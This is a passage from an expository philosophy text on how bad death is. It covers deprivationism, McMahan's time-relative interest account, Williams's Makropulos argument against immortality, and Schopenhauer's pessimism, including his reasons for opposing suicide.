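Deprivationists could instead accept the symmetry and draw the opposite conclusion to Lucretius, who wanted us to become as calm about death as we are about the time before birth. Feldman suggested that we should at least try to see a late birth as bad, as we already see an early death. He admitted that we feel quite differently about the two, but thought the difference irrational.

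Kaufman finds this even harder to accept than Lucretius's advice. It does sound absurd to mourn not having been alive to enjoy the 1960s. The Stoic philosopher Seneca thought a man would be an utter fool to weep because he had not been alive a thousand years ago, and just as foolish to weep because he would not be alive a thousand years from now.

Warren points out that the argument depends heavily on the figure of a thousand years. Nobody can reasonably hope to live that long, but a twenty-year-old who learns that he will die before he is thirty may well have something to regret. Seneca extends the argument to early deaths with the Stoic doctrine that fate has fixed the date of our death, so we never had any later years to lose. But if fate fixes everything, it also fixed the date on which a burglar would take your painting, and the same reasoning would imply that you lost nothing in the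 theft.

The idea is easier to accept if it is only about value, not grief. If Ruth really could have been born in 1960 and lived until 2020, that life would have contained more good, and a deprivationist can say so without expecting her to be sad. By Draper's test of what someone could reasonably have expected, it makes sense to be disappointed by an early death but not by a late birth, since nobody was ever on course to be born twenty years before they were. This explains why Kagan's victims would be upset about the asteroid but not about when they were born.

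People do care somewhat about how much life they have behind them. According to the Stanford entry, most people who were going to die tomorrow would rather have had a thousand glorious years than fifty. Parfit thought death could be less distressing for people who learned to care equally about past and future. Near the end of life, they would still be sorry that few pleasures lay ahead, but they would have all their earlier pleasures to set against that.

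## How bad death is at different ages, and whether it can come too late

On the deprivation account, a death is worse the more good life it prevents. This implies, as expected, that dying at twenty is worse than dying at eighty. But a newborn has even more life ahead than a twenty-year-old, so the newborn's death should be worse still. Many people instead judge the young adult's death to be worse.

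The problem gets worse for even earlier deaths. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, McMahan supposes that we begin to exist when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, probably about 28 weeks after conception. The deprivation formula then implies that dying is a greater misfortune for a fetus of that age than for a teenager, which he finds hard to believe. The Global Burden of Disease study, which measures the harm diseases do around the world, uses the same reasoning but counts lives only from birth. McMahan says this gives priority to saving a number of very premature babies over saving a larger number of ten-year-olds, which he calls a terrible mistake.

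Millum (2015), in *Age and Death*, discusses another of McMahan's arguments. Most people think that we begin to exist at conception, and by a conservative estimate two out of three human embryos and fetuses die naturally before birth. Anyone who thought that each of these deaths was as bad for the victim as an adult's death would see a continuing catastrophe and demand far more research into preventing it, but hardly anyone does. Bradley suggested that people may accept that the harm is enormous but think it matters less because a fetus has a lower moral status. Millum replies that people seem to think the harm is small, and don't seem to be disregarding an enormous one.

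### Psychological connection

McMahan's explanation starts from an argument of Parfit's, in which a surgeon transplants the two halves of a dying man's brain into the bodies of his two identical brothers, whose own brains no longer work. If only one half were transplanted, the man would survive in that brother's body. When both operations succeed, there are two people, and he can't be both of them. Parfit concluded that the man ceases to exist, but that this is nothing like an ordinary death, because his relation to each of the two contains most of what he wanted from survival. So the relations that normally go along with being the same person, rather than identity itself, make it rational for people to care about their own future in a special way.

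The most important of these relations is psychological connection. McMahan's *Introduction: Utilitarianism and Interests* gives as examples an experience and a later memory of it, a desire and its later satisfaction or frustration, and a belief or character trait that lasts over time. Overlapping chains of these connections make up psychological continuity. A woman of eighty may remember nothing she did at five, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being five. McMahan adds that both ends of a connection must belong to the same working brain, so a perfect replica of her would not be connected to her.

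Identity is all or nothing, while psychological connections can be strong or weak. McMahan therefore proposes that the strength of someone's interest in a future good depends on how large the good is and how closely they are now related to the self who would enjoy it. He calls this a time-relative interest. On this view, how bad death is for someone depends on the strength of their time-relative interest in living when they die.

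McMahan gives no formula, but the simplest one multiplies the value of each lost year by the strength of the person's connection to it. Suppose every year is worth 10 and everyone would otherwise live to eighty. An adult's connection is 0.9 to the next twenty years, 0.7 to the twenty after that and 0.5 to the following twenty. A newborn's connection is 0.1 to the first twenty years and 0.02 to the rest.

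| Age at death | Years lost | Deprivation account | Time-relative interest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 80 | −800 | −(20 + 12) = −32 |
| Twenty | 60 | −600 | −(180 + 140 + 100) = −420 |
| Sixty | 20 | −200 | −180 |

The fractions are invented, and changing them can change which death is worst. If the newborn's connection to every later year were 0.6, the loss would be 480 and the newborn's death would again be the worst. McMahan thinks the connection is far weaker. A newborn doesn't know it has a future and has no plans for it, and very little of its mental life will carry over into adulthood. In a passage Millum quotes, McMahan says that the lost future "might just as well have belonged to someone else".

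Children don't stay in this condition for long. Millum points out that five-year-olds have lasting memories and close friends, understand the difference between past and future, and may already have interests they will keep all their lives. He thinks they have everything the account could reasonably require. If so, the worst age to die may be quite early in childhood, when connections have become strong and nearly all of life still lies ahead. McMahan says it is hard to be confident about which age is worst.

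The last column of the table measures how much someone had at stake when they died, not how good their life was. So it does not imply that someone who died at twenty would have been better off dying at birth, and McMahan does not believe this. Twenty good years are worth 200, and a newborn who dies has none of them.

### Whether infants lose more than this

John Broome objected that, from his perspective as an adult, dying as an infant would have been a great loss to him, because he would have missed everything good that has happened to him since. McMahan answers that an infant who dies never becomes an adult who could look back, so no adult's interest in having survived is frustrated. He adds that adults can also be glad that their parents conceived them, yet few people think this gives anyone a reason not to use contraception. Broome could reply that the cases differ because an infant,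 unlike someone never conceived, already exists. They disagree about whether being the same individual matters at all when the psychological connections between infant and adult are missing.

In *The Badness of Dying Early*, Broome raises problems for two interpretations of McMahan's account. He then offers a different defence of the judgement that dying is less bad for the infant, rather than going back to the deprivation account's ranking.

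McMahan describes a case that poses a problem for his own account. A fetus will die painlessly unless doctors treat it. The treatment will cause it moderate suffering for a few weeks, followed by some years in a neutral condition and then many years of happiness. The fetus has almost no time-relative interest in that distant happiness, so on his account the weeks of suffering seem to count against treatment and almost nothing seems to count in favor of it. Yet McMahan suspects that most people would think the doctors ought to treat it. If they are right, the interests the individual would later have must count for something, even though they will never exist without the treatment. But if those interests count, it is harder to explain why an early death matters so little.

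He considers limiting the concession to suffering. We would then have a reason to prevent the suffering a fetus would later undergo, but no reason to keep the fetus alive for the happiness it would later enjoy. Ordinary lives would still be acceptable, because happiness can compensate for suffering even when it gives no reason to extend a life. But the proposal gives the wrong answer about the treatment, unless we are willing to change our minds about that case.

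A related difficulty is that if infants have so little stake in their distant future, injuring one in a way that will make its adult life worse may seem almost harmless. McMahan used to reply that an injured infant will grow up to have strong interests that the injury frustrates, while an infant who dies will not. He now thinks this reply often fails. An early injury can change whom someone meets, what work they do and whom they love, and an adult may reasonably prefer the life they have to a better one without those people. But an adult's being glad to have their actual children doesn't seem to make the earlier injury all right.

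None of this makes it permissible to kill an infant. McMahan notes that killing a person with only one day left to live can be seriously wrong even though the victim loses very little. He explains this by the respect we owe to autonomous persons, which doesn't obviously extend to infants. Many people instead believe that every human being has a high moral status, and they can accept his view of what an infant loses without changing their view of killing. But, as McMahan argues, they then have to explain why a being with so little mental life has that status.

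### Three medicines

Campbell (2019), in *Health Care Rationing and the Badness of Death*, argues that putting young adults ahead of newborns leads to circular priorities. In Campbell's example, Alex and Ben are newborns with fatal diseases, and we can send only one of three medicines to the clinic. Every year that either child lives will be equally good.

| Medicine | Alex dies at | Ben dies at |
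|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 80 |
| Y | 30 | 80 |
| Z | 70 | 0 |

If only X and Y are available, we should choose Y, because it gives Alex thirty years without shortening Ben's life. If only Y and Z are available, someone who puts young adults first should choose Z, because it prevents Alex from dying at thirty, even though Ben then dies as a newborn. But if only X and Z are available, we should choose X, because the choice is between two newborns, and eighty years for one is better than seventy for the other. We would then prefer Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z, so Campbell concludes that we should stop putting young adults first.

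Millum measures each death by the victim's interests when it would happen, so Alex's death at thirty counts as the death of a young adult, even though Alex is a newborn when we choose. This avoids a problem in a case Broome had earlier imagined, in which a baby and a young adult have diseases that will kill them both in thirty years unless a doctor treats them now. If the doctor went by their present interests, she would treat the adult, and in thirty years she would wish that she had treated the baby. By Millum's rule she should treat the baby, who will be thirty when the disease would kill.

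McMahan, in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account*, accepts the circle and tries to show that it is harmless. On his account, saving someone who has just begun to exist is much like creating a new person, and he thinks we have a weaker reason to do that than to help someone who already has a stake in the future. Alex's thirty years are a gain of the weaker sort when we compare Y with X, but a life cut short when we compare Y with Z, because by then Alex will have a strong interest in reaching seventy. Since the years count differently in different comparisons, McMahan says, it isn't surprising that the comparisons form a circle.

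This explains how the circle arises, but following it would still be awkward. McMahan thinks there is a strong case for choosing Y if all three medicines are available. Suppose we are about to send Y when we learn that the clinic has run out of X. We weren't going to send X anyway, but now we have to switch to Z and let Ben die. It seems better to give up the rule about whom to save. Someone can still believe that dying at thirty is a greater misfortune for Alex than dying at birth is for Ben, because a rescuer may also have to consider how much life each would have in total.

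### Categorical desires

Bernard Williams thought that a premature death is a misfortune because it thwarts what he called categorical desires, which don't depend on the assumption that one will be alive. If Ruth wants to finish her guide to an island's plants, she has a reason to go on living, because she has to be alive to write it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a father who wants his daughter to have a good start in life. By contrast, a man may want good teeth for as long as he lives, but this gives him no reason to go on living. Williams thought that categorical desires give our lives meaning as well as moving us to continue them.

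Deprivationists judge how bad a death is by how good the person's remaining years would have been, while Williams looks at what the person already cared about. The two approaches can disagree, as they do about Bramble's Luna, who lost years of poetry that she had not yet come to want. Newborns' lack of categorical desires also helps to explain the judgement about their deaths, and McMahan lists it among several factors that make an infant's death a lesser misfortune.

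Some adults have no categorical desires either. Voorhoeve's Epicurean sage has trained herself to have almost none, and someone with severe depression may no longer want anything enough to live for it. If death could be bad only by thwarting categorical desires, it would be no misfortune for either of them. That seems badly wrong about the person with depression. Losing interest in everything is a common symptom of the illness and often lifts with treatment, so someone who wants nothing now may have a great deal to live for next year. On the deprivation account, death would be bad for them because it takes away that future, whether or not they can want it now.

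A theory based on desires can count it too. As the Stanford entry points out, death can harm people by preventing them from forming and fulfilling new desires, as well as by thwarting the ones they already have. This is a reason to treat Williams's idea as an account of only one of the things that make death bad. Someone with no categorical desires could then still lose something by dying.

### The Makropulos argument

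Williams used categorical desires to argue that living for ever would be bad for us. His example in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at 42 for three hundred years, and everything has become boring and joyless to her.

Williams's argument is a dilemma about character. Suppose first that a person's character stays the same. Their categorical desires belong to that character, and someone with that character can want and do only so many things. Given endless time, they will do them all and have nothing left to live for except more of the same. Williams expected this to produce an oppressive boredom, which Schopenhauer thought we already know from ordinary life.

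The boredom might be prevented if the person's character changed and new categorical desires replaced the old ones. But Williams set two conditions for an endless life to be worth wanting. First, "it should clearly be me who lives forever". Second, the later life has to be suitably related to the aims that now make me want to survive. If none of my present aims or character will remain, it isn't obvious why I should look forward to that life as mine.

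Most of the replies address the claim that a fixed character leads to boredom. John Martin Fischer argued in 1994 that people can enjoy some pleasures repeatedly without exhausting them, and his later examples include good meals and music. Such pleasures become tiresome if we repeat them without a break, but people normally space them out. The philosopher Phillip Bricker says that he wants Thai food this week and the week after, and can see no point at which he would stop wanting it. Shelly Kagan, who also likes Thai food, imagines varying it with Italian and Ethiopian, doing philosophy in the morning and going to the theatre at night, but finds that even this becomes a nightmare when he thinks of it going on for all eternity.

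Neither of them has experienced it, so it is hard to know how much to trust their reactions. Kagan may be imagining an eternity all at once, which even an immortal would not have to live through. But enjoying something a thousand times is poor evidence that one would enjoy it a billion times. Forgetting would help, because old pleasures could become new again, but someone who had forgotten most of their past would be close to the other half of Williams's dilemma. Connie Rosati suggests that the argument may show only that endless life would be bad for people with few interests who get bored easily.

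Williams's claim about a changing character seems weaker. Most people expect their interests to change and don't regard this as a kind of death. A ten-year-old has few of the aims she will have at forty, but it would be strange to conclude that she has little reason to want to grow up. The Stanford entry argues that a very long life could remain continuous even if its distant stages had little direct connection. People could also take up new projects that build on the old ones instead of replacing them all at once. Williams also doesn't say that someone whose character changed would definitely be a different person. He argued elsewhere that identity depends on the body, so he presumably thought that people survive such changes.

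In 2022 Fischer questioned the assumption, shared by most people on both sides, that a life is worth choosing only if it contains projects that give it meaning. He thinks a person without such projects could still enjoy food, music and company, and says he himself would choose such a life over none. He compares it to the life of one of his pampered cats. He accepts that a person can become too bored to enjoy anything, and that such a life would not be worth choosing. But running out of categorical desires isn't the same as becoming that bored, so Williams needs a further argument that one leads to the other.

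### Whether experience always makes up for pain

Nagel disagreed with Williams that death can stop being a misfortune, because he thought experience is good in itself, whatever its contents. He thought that if there is no limit to how much life it would be good to have, then perhaps "a bad end is in store for us all", however old we are.

The Stanford entry takes this to mean that the value of experience outweighs any amount of suffering, and replies with the case of the anaesthetised patient. If unconsciousness can be better than experience for an hour, it could presumably be better for longer.

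If someone's future contains only severe, unrelieved pain, living longer could be worse for them. If each month of experience is worth 10 in itself and each month of this pain is worth −30, every extra month lowers the total by 20. Raising the value of experience to 40 would make the total positive, but worse pain could outweigh that too. For living longer to always be better, the value of experience would have to increase whenever the pain did, and it is hard to see why it should. Real cases are less simple, because doctors can often reduce pain and nobody can be certain that a future contains nothing else.

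Nagel says that a life can be worth living even when its bad contents outweigh its good ones. This doesn't imply that experience itself can make up for unlimited pain. If he meant only that experience has some value of its own, his view is easier to defend, but it no longer follows that death is always a misfortune overall.

### More life and endless life

Most people who would like to live longer are not asking to live for ever. Mosakas distinguishes modest life extension, which would add a few decades at most, from radical extension, which might add centuries. Neither would make people immortal, since even people who didn't age could still die from accidents, violence or disease. On one estimate, they would live for about 6,000 years. Most supporters of life extension are interested in extra years of good health, since few people want several more decades of severe decline.

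The bioethicist Leon Kass objects even to a modest extension of the human lifespan, asking whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25 per cent more games. Perhaps they wouldn't, but Mosakas replies that extra years don't have to be as exciting as the earlier ones. For death to be bad on the deprivation account, the years it takes away would only have to contain more good than bad. People can also take up new activities when they tire of old ones, and Mosakas thinks some categorical desires renew themselves as circumstances change.

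Kass also argues that we take life seriously only because our time is limited. This might be a problem for immortals, although Fischer doubts even that. An immortal with a broken leg would want a painkiller immediately, and an immortal in love would not be happy to wait two thousand years. The objection is much weaker if people only live to 120, because their time would still be limited. Mosakas is more worried about whether everyone could afford the treatments and how they would affect the population, and he thinks such problems might outweigh the benefits in practice.

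Williams argued that endless life would eventually become unbearable, but he gave no age at which this would happen. It might take three hundred years or thirty thousand, so his argument gives an eighty-year-old very little reason to refuse another twenty healthy years. McMahan's account suggests another way someone could want more life without wanting endless life. Psychological connections usually weaken over time, so a woman of eighty may have a strong interest in reaching a hundred and hardly any in reaching a thousand. If she lived to 980, she could then have a strong interest in reaching a thousand.

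## Schopenhauer's case that non-existence is preferable

Epicurus rebuked people who say that it would be good not to be born. Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) accepted Epicurus's argument about death, but he also thought that human life ought not to exist. He argued for this in the first volume of *The World as Will and Idea* (1818; 1909 edition) and in a volume of supplementary essays (1844). He did not think it followed that people should end their lives, and he argued against suicide.

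Schopenhauer argued against optimism, especially that of Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who held that a perfectly wise and good God must have created the best of all possible worlds. As Simmons explains in *Schopenhauer's Pessimism*, optimists don't have to deny that people suffer. They can say that suffering is accidental and avoidable, and that life is still desirable. Schopenhauer tried to show that suffering is part of the nature of life, so better luck or government could never remove it.

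### The will to live

Immanuel Kant argued that we know things only as they appear to us, because our minds supply the space, time and causal order in which we experience them. Schopenhauer agreed, but thought we have one clue to what lies behind the appearances. We can watch our own hands move, as we might watch a stone move, but we also know the movement from the inside, as an act of will.

Schopenhauer concluded that everything in nature is, in itself, will. By this he meant a blind striving with no final goal, not conscious choice, and he called it the will to live. He says gravity would keep pulling even if the whole universe had rolled itself into a ball. A plant grows until it produces a seed, and then the seed starts growing. A conscious creature suffers when something blocks its striving and is satisfied when the striving reaches its aim, but only until the next striving begins.

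### Wanting as suffering

Sections 56 and 57 of the first volume contain an argument that starts from this picture:

1. To live is to strive for one thing after another, with no final goal.
2. All striving springs from a lack.
3. A lack is suffering for as long as it lasts.
4. No satisfaction lasts, and each one is the start of a new striving.
5. So suffering is part of the nature of life.

Premise 3 seems false of many ordinary desires, since someone can want world peace or good weather without being in pain. Simmons answers that Schopenhauer uses "desire" to mean an active effort to fill some need, not an idle wish.

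This helps with the weather, but people often enjoy active effort as well. Ruth, the botanist from the earlier examples, worked on her guide for eight years. If lacking something is suffering, she suffered that whole time because she lacked a finished guide, even if she loved the work. A hungry man walking to a good restaurant may enjoy his appetite. People who run or dance usually enjoy it while they are doing it, not just when they stop.

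Schopenhauer comes close to admitting this. He says that rich and poor alike enjoy what they hope to gain by their efforts, not what they already have. He also says that life is happiest when wishes and satisfactions follow each other neither too quickly nor too slowly. He thinks this is because such a rhythm keeps suffering to a minimum, but it is at least as natural to say that people like having something to work towards.

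The argument is more convincing if premise 3 covers only bodily needs. Hunger, cold and exhaustion hurt if unrelieved, and they come back however often we relieve them. Schopenhauer describes the life of the body as a constantly postponed death, just as walking is a constantly prevented fall. But people who eat regularly are hardly ever in pain from hunger. So the narrower premise establishes the important point that everyone is always exposed to suffering, but not that suffering makes up most of anyone's life.

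He also suggests that each person's temperament may fix the amount of pain in their life, an idea he calls paradoxical but not absurd. In support, he says that we see as many glad faces among the poor as among the rich, that people mostly return to their usual mood after a disaster or a triumph, and that when one great worry ends, another soon replaces it. If he is right, improving our circumstances would help us less than we expect. But temperaments differ, and someone whose fixed amount of pain was small could still have a very good life.

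### Satisfaction as relief

The argument about wanting leaves open whether pleasure might make up for the suffering. Section 58 tries to close this gap with the claim that pleasure is negative, meaning that it is only the removal of something bad:

1. Every pleasure is the satisfaction of a want.
2. Satisfying a want does nothing except end it.
3. So a pleasure is only relief from pain.
4. When no new want arises, boredom does, and boredom is painful too.
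5. So life consists of pain, boredom and relief from them, and nothing in it is good in its own right.

In the best-known image from these sections, life swings "like a pendulum backwards and forwards between pain and ennui".

If hedonism is true and pleasure is only the absence of pain, every life that contains any pain has a value below zero, however pleasant it seemed to the person living it. Brown's life, with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain, earlier came to 4. If pleasure is only the absence of pain, the 12 becomes 0 and the total falls to −8.

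Schopenhauer supports the claim with some good observations. We feel pain but not painlessness, and we notice health, youth and freedom mainly after losing them. Time passes slowly when we are miserable and quickly when we are happy. Plays and novels take the hero through endless dangers and end when he reaches his goal, because, Schopenhauer thinks, continuing would show that reaching it had made him no happier. He also observes that once people had put all their torments into hell, they had only boredom left for heaven.

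The remark about health seems right, but we notice other kinds of good while we have them. Simmons gives examples of pleasures that no want precedes, such as smelling someone's cooking from another room, finding a new food delicious, or being woken by beautiful music. A defender could say that these people had wants they were unaware of, but an unfelt want isn't a pain, so satisfying it can't be relief from one. Simmons also points out that if the pleasure of a meal came from satisfying a want, it should fade as the want does, but we can savour something for quite a while without enjoying it any less.

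Schopenhauer makes an exception for the contemplation of beauty. He says that while we contemplate it we stop wanting anything, so our happiness doesn't follow a want and needn't lead to boredom. He adds that this happiness is brief, that few people have the talent for it, and that those few suffer more than others do. He may have underestimated how many people can enjoy a view or a song, but even if he didn't, the exception makes premise 1 false. We then need to know how much of this happiness there is, and we can't learn that just by thinking about the nature of wanting.

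Boredom is unpleasant. Schopenhauer notes that a prison system in Philadelphia punished people with only solitude and idleness, and that prisoners found it terrible. But people who have satisfied their wants for the moment aren't always bored. They may doze in the sun or sit with friends.

In a later work, Schopenhauer argued that boredom shows life has no positive value in itself. If it did, simply existing would satisfy us, and we would never be bored. This contradicts Nagel, who thought that experience is good in itself. Simmons objects that bored people may fail to notice the value of their existence. Schopenhauer's own remarks about health support this objection. If we don't notice how good it is to be healthy until we are ill, our feeling that bare existence is empty is weak evidence that it has no value.

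A defender could give up the claim that pleasure is negative and say instead that life contains far more pain than pleasure. Schopenhauer would take the optimist through hospitals, prisons and battlefields. Elsewhere he tells anyone who thinks pleasure outweighs pain to compare the feelings of an animal that is eating another with those of the animal being eaten. But an animal spends most of its life in neither position. As Simmons says, such examples won't persuade a determined optimist unless we have some way of adding up pleasures and pains. Schopenhauer himself was wary of relying on them because he feared readers would take them for mere declamation about human misery. The argument also assumes that pleasure and pain are all that count. On an objective list theory, friendship or knowledge could make a life good even if it contained more pain than pleasure.

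### Whether happiness can make up for suffering

Wanting, relief and boredom are all complaints about what life contains. Simmons distinguishes complaints of this kind from complaints about how life is structured. He thinks Schopenhauer's arguments against optimism are mainly about life's contents, while his arguments for pessimism, the stronger view that existing is worse than not existing, are about its structure. The most important structural complaint is in chapter 46 of the supplementary essays, and scholars call it the compensation argument. It applies even if pleasures are perfectly real and there are a great many of them:

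1. If we ought to be glad that the world exists, the happiness in it must make up for the suffering.
2. One person's happiness doesn't undo another person's suffering, and my happiness now doesn't undo my suffering in the past.
3. Happiness that doesn't undo suffering can't make up for it.
4. The world contains suffering.
5. So we should be sorry that the world exists, and its non-existence would be preferable.

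Schopenhauer argues that we don't need to work out whether there is more good or evil in the world, because "the mere existence of evil decides the matter". He says his conclusion would still be true if there were a hundred times less evil, and he quotes the Italian poet Petrarch, who wrote that a thousand pleasures are not worth one torment. Replacing "the world" with "this person's life" gives a version of the argument about an individual.

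Suppose a woman lives happily for ninety years and her only pain is a single pinprick. If the happiness is worth 1,000 and the pinprick −1, most people would say that her life is worth about 999. According to the compensation argument, it would be better if she did not exist. Schopenhauer seems prepared to accept this, since he says that life could be worthwhile only if there were "absolutely no suffering". The conclusion is even harder to believe on Simmons's interpretation, which allows happiness to make up for a pain that occurs at the same time. Whether it would be better if the woman did not exist would then depend on whether the pinprick came while she was laughing at a joke or a minute later.

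Premise 3 is the mistake. A day's wages don't undo a tiring day's work, but they can still make it worthwhile. Suffering doesn't undo happiness either, so an optimist could point out that today's misery can't abolish last year's joy, and conclude that the mere existence of good makes existence preferable. Schopenhauer has to explain why the mere existence of suffering would settle the question if the mere existence of happiness doesn't.

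Scholars disagree about whether Schopenhauer has an explanation. In *Individual vs. World in Schopenhauer's Pessimism*, Hassan argues that the compensation argument depends on the claim that pleasure is negative, and quotes David Woods's comparison to a pair of scales on which the will always has its thumb. If Hassan is right, the savoured meal and the unexpected music are problems for this argument too. Simmons thinks Schopenhauer meant the argument to work even if pleasure is positive. On that reading, it doesn't need the claim that pleasure is negative, but premise 3 is left without support.

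Simmons attacks the argument with cases in which people choose to suffer. Parents make sacrifices for their children and students put up with hard years for a career, and both often think it was worth it. Schopenhauer could reply that this works only for suffering people accept voluntarily. Babies in pain haven't agreed to anything, and they don't yet care about the adults they will become. Since every baby suffers a little, every life would still contain some suffering that nothing makes up for. But this reply faces the same problem as the pinprick, because it means that a few nights of colic are enough to make eighty happy years regrettable.

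The argument would be better if it were limited to terrible suffering. Petrarch was writing about torment, and Schopenhauer's example is someone who dies in agony while thousands of others live happily. Many people who dismiss the pinprick example will hesitate here, because no amount of pleasure enjoyed by strangers can compensate a person who was tortured to death. In this form the argument is a serious challenge to anyone who calls the world good. However, it no longer applies to every human life, because many lives contain no comparable suffering. It also doesn't quite establish that an empty world would be preferable, since we can believe that nothing will ever compensate the victim and still be glad, on the whole, that there are people.

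### What the dead would say

Chapter 41 argues from how people would judge life if they could judge it fairly:

1. People cling to life because of the will to live, and not because they have judged it to be good.
2. So the fact that they cling to it is no evidence that it is good.
3. If people judged by experience and reflection alone, they would favour not being.
4. So not being is preferable.

To support premise 1, Schopenhauer points out that animals flee from danger without knowing what death is. To support premise 3, he imagines knocking on the graves and asking the dead whether they would like to rise again, and says "they would shake their heads". He thinks anyone who could have seen and tested life beforehand would have declined it. In the first volume, he says that a sincere and clear-headed man, at the end of his life, would perhaps never want to live it again.

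The first half of the argument is strong. If creatures would cling to life whether or not it was good, their clinging to it isn't evidence that life is good or bad. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on premise 3.

The image of the dead is less helpful than it looks. On the termination assumption, there is nobody in the graves to ask. If we imagine somebody there, we are probably imagining people resting peacefully, who naturally don't want to get up. Even if we trust their answer, people can decline to rise again without wishing that they had never lived. Someone who has finished a long novel may not want to start it again but may still be glad to have read it. Similarly, the sincere man at the end of his life may not want to repeat it but may still be glad to have lived. Living the same life twice is different from living longer, and neither is the alternative to never having existed.

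Simmons describes another argument that might support premise 3. Schopenhauer compares life to a business that doesn't cover its costs. People work extremely hard and get in return a short postponement of death and a few moments without want. A defender of life will say that people also get music, friends and children. Schopenhauer answers that nothing which passes away has real value. But, as Simmons replies, something can be good without lasting forever. And if joys are worthless because they end, pains should be equally unimportant, since they end too, and existing would then be no worse than not existing.

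Critics have also doubted whether gloomy judgements about life come from reflection. Smith (2014), in *Philosophical Pessimism*, quotes Bertrand Russell's view that optimism and pessimism are matters of temperament, and Friedrich Nietzsche's accusation that Schopenhauer forced the image of his own torment on everything else. Smith thinks this dismisses pessimism too quickly. If life really were constant suffering, only a deluded person could be cheerful about it, so the dispute is partly about facts. But Smith also concludes that neither side can settle the question in the world as it is. The charge of bias applies in both directions, because the will to live may make life look better than it is and depression can make it look much worse. People who have recovered from depression often no longer believe what they were certain of while they were ill.

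We could improve the argument by asking living people instead of the dead, choosing those who know what life is like and have put aside their fear of dying. That would be a fair test if we can trust their answers. But they might not all give the answer Schopenhauer expects, and people with very different lives might disagree.

### How much depends on the metaphysics

Few philosophers now accept Schopenhauer's claim that gravity and plants are forms of a single will, but some of what he says about life could be true even if that claim is false.

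| Argument | What the metaphysics adds | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting is suffering | A guarantee that striving can never reach a final goal | Bodily needs keep returning, and they hurt when nobody meets them |
| Satisfaction is relief | An explanation of why no satisfaction lasts | Some pleasures are only relief, and some advantages go unnoticed |
| Compensation | A reason to think that progress can never abolish suffering | The whole argument, including its faulty premise 3 |
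| Reflection | A source for our attachment to life | The whole argument, if evolution could produce the same attachment |

Removing the will weakens the first two arguments most. Without it, they are generalisations about human psychology, and the exceptions refute them, because Schopenhauer wanted to show that no life could be otherwise. The compensation argument doesn't mention the will, and the version about terrible suffering is just as strong without it. The argument from reflection also needs very little metaphysics. Animals that fought to stay alive would have left more offspring than animals that didn't, and that would explain our attachment to life as well as the will does. Hassan notes that Charles Darwin cited Schopenhauer with approval on a related point, that sexual attraction serves the species while people think they are serving themselves. None of the four arguments, with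 or without the metaphysics, establishes that every human life is worse than not existing.

Hassan thinks the metaphysics supports a different complaint, about the world itself, that doesn't depend on adding up pleasures and pains. If everything is one will, then whenever one creature eats another, the will is feeding on itself. One of Schopenhauer's examples is an Australian ant whose head and tail fight each other when it is cut in half, the head biting and the tail stinging. He thought a world like this was a kind of contradiction and existed for no purpose. On this view, the trouble with human striving is that it has no purpose, rather than that it always hurts.

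Hassan also identifies a serious difficulty with this complaint. Schopenhauer agrees with Kant that we can give reasons only for things within experience, so it is hard to see how he can call reality as a whole a mistake. And people don't usually need the universe to have a purpose in order to have purposes of their own. If Ruth had finished her guide and her neighbours had used it, her work would have achieved what she wanted, even if the will that moves everything has no aim.

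### Preferable for whom

When Schopenhauer says that not existing is preferable, he might mean that it is better for the person. He suggests this when he writes of the "lost paradise of non-existence" and says that the time before we were born was a very comfortable state. But in the same chapter he defends Epicurus by arguing that everything good or bad presupposes existence, and even consciousness. If so, nobody was ever comfortable before being born, and not existing can't be good for anyone. He could stop agreeing with Epicurus and side with the deprivationists. He could then compare longer lives with shorter ones, but if Brown is right, he still couldn't compare a life with never existing.

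Schopenhauer might instead mean that it would be better if the *world* did not exist. Hassan calls this world-pessimism and distinguishes it from individual-pessimism, the claim that an individual's non-existence is preferable. Schopenhauer often moves between them without warning, but neither follows from the other. Even if most lives were bad, the world might be good for another reason, such as its beauty. And someone who thinks the world's horrors outweigh everything good in it can still think their own life, or their daughter's, is well worth living.

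Nietzsche objected that nobody could judge the value of life as a whole without standing outside it. Hassan replies that we can compare this world with other possible worlds just by imagining them. Schopenhauer himself raises a more awkward problem when he says, in a passage Hassan quotes, that worth is always worth *for* someone. If nothing existed, there would be nobody for whom that was better. World-pessimists therefore need to reject his account of worth and hold that one state of affairs can be better than another without being better for anybody. Some philosophers accept this, but others find it hard to understand.

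Third, "preferable" could mean that a well-informed person would choose not to exist. This fits both the image of the dead and the remark that anyone would have declined life after testing it. Nobody can choose anything before they exist, but we can ask whether someone who knew everything a particular life would contain would want it to take place. This is the clearest of the three meanings but the least favourable to Schopenhauer's general conclusion, because the answer depends on the life. A person might reasonably decline a short life of constant pain and accept one like Ruth's.

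The test is also about whether a life was worth starting. Someone who agreed with Schopenhauer that they would have refused life at the start could still have good reasons to keep living.

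## Why Schopenhauer does not recommend suicide

Schopenhauer thought that not existing would be preferable to a life like ours, yet he argued against suicide. Many readers find this inconsistent, and he could see why. *Schopenhauer on the Futility of Suicide* (Marshall, 2024) quotes his remarks on Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech, where he says that complete non-being would be better than our condition but implies that suicide doesn't provide it. In his view, death ends the person without ending what makes life bad, and the only real release is a change people undergo while alive.

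### The fear of death

One of Schopenhauer's arguments for pessimism was that people cling to life because of the will to live, not because they have found life good. In chapter 41 of the supplementary essays, he says that the fear of death is "only the reverse side of the will to live". He gives two reasons for thinking that this fear has no rational ground.

Schopenhauer gives two reasons for thinking that non-existence isn't bad for us. The first, from Lucretius, is that we aren't horrified by the time before our birth, when we also didn't exist. He rejects the reply that we have now tasted life and found it delightful, because he thinks experience of life would sooner make us long for non-existence. The second, from Epicurus, is that nothing can be bad for someone who has no consciousness. Schopenhauer adds that we lose consciousness in sleep without any harm.

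Schopenhauer concludes that the part of us that knows has no reason to fear death, and that the fear comes entirely from the part that wills. He also points out that we admire people who face death calmly and think less of those who cling to life at any cost, which he says would be strange if life were a gift from good gods.

Schopenhauer may well be right about where the fear of death comes from. His explanation would also help solve Lucretius's puzzle, since a creature that strives to stay alive is concerned with its future. But the origin of a fear doesn't settle whether it is justified. A fear of heights can be instinctive and still be sensible. We also admire people who are calm before a painful operation, even though the pain is bad. Neither of his two reasons rebuts the deprivationist objection that death is bad because of the good it prevents. To rebut it, he needs either his pessimism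 to be true or Epicurus to be right that a loss nobody feels is not an evil.
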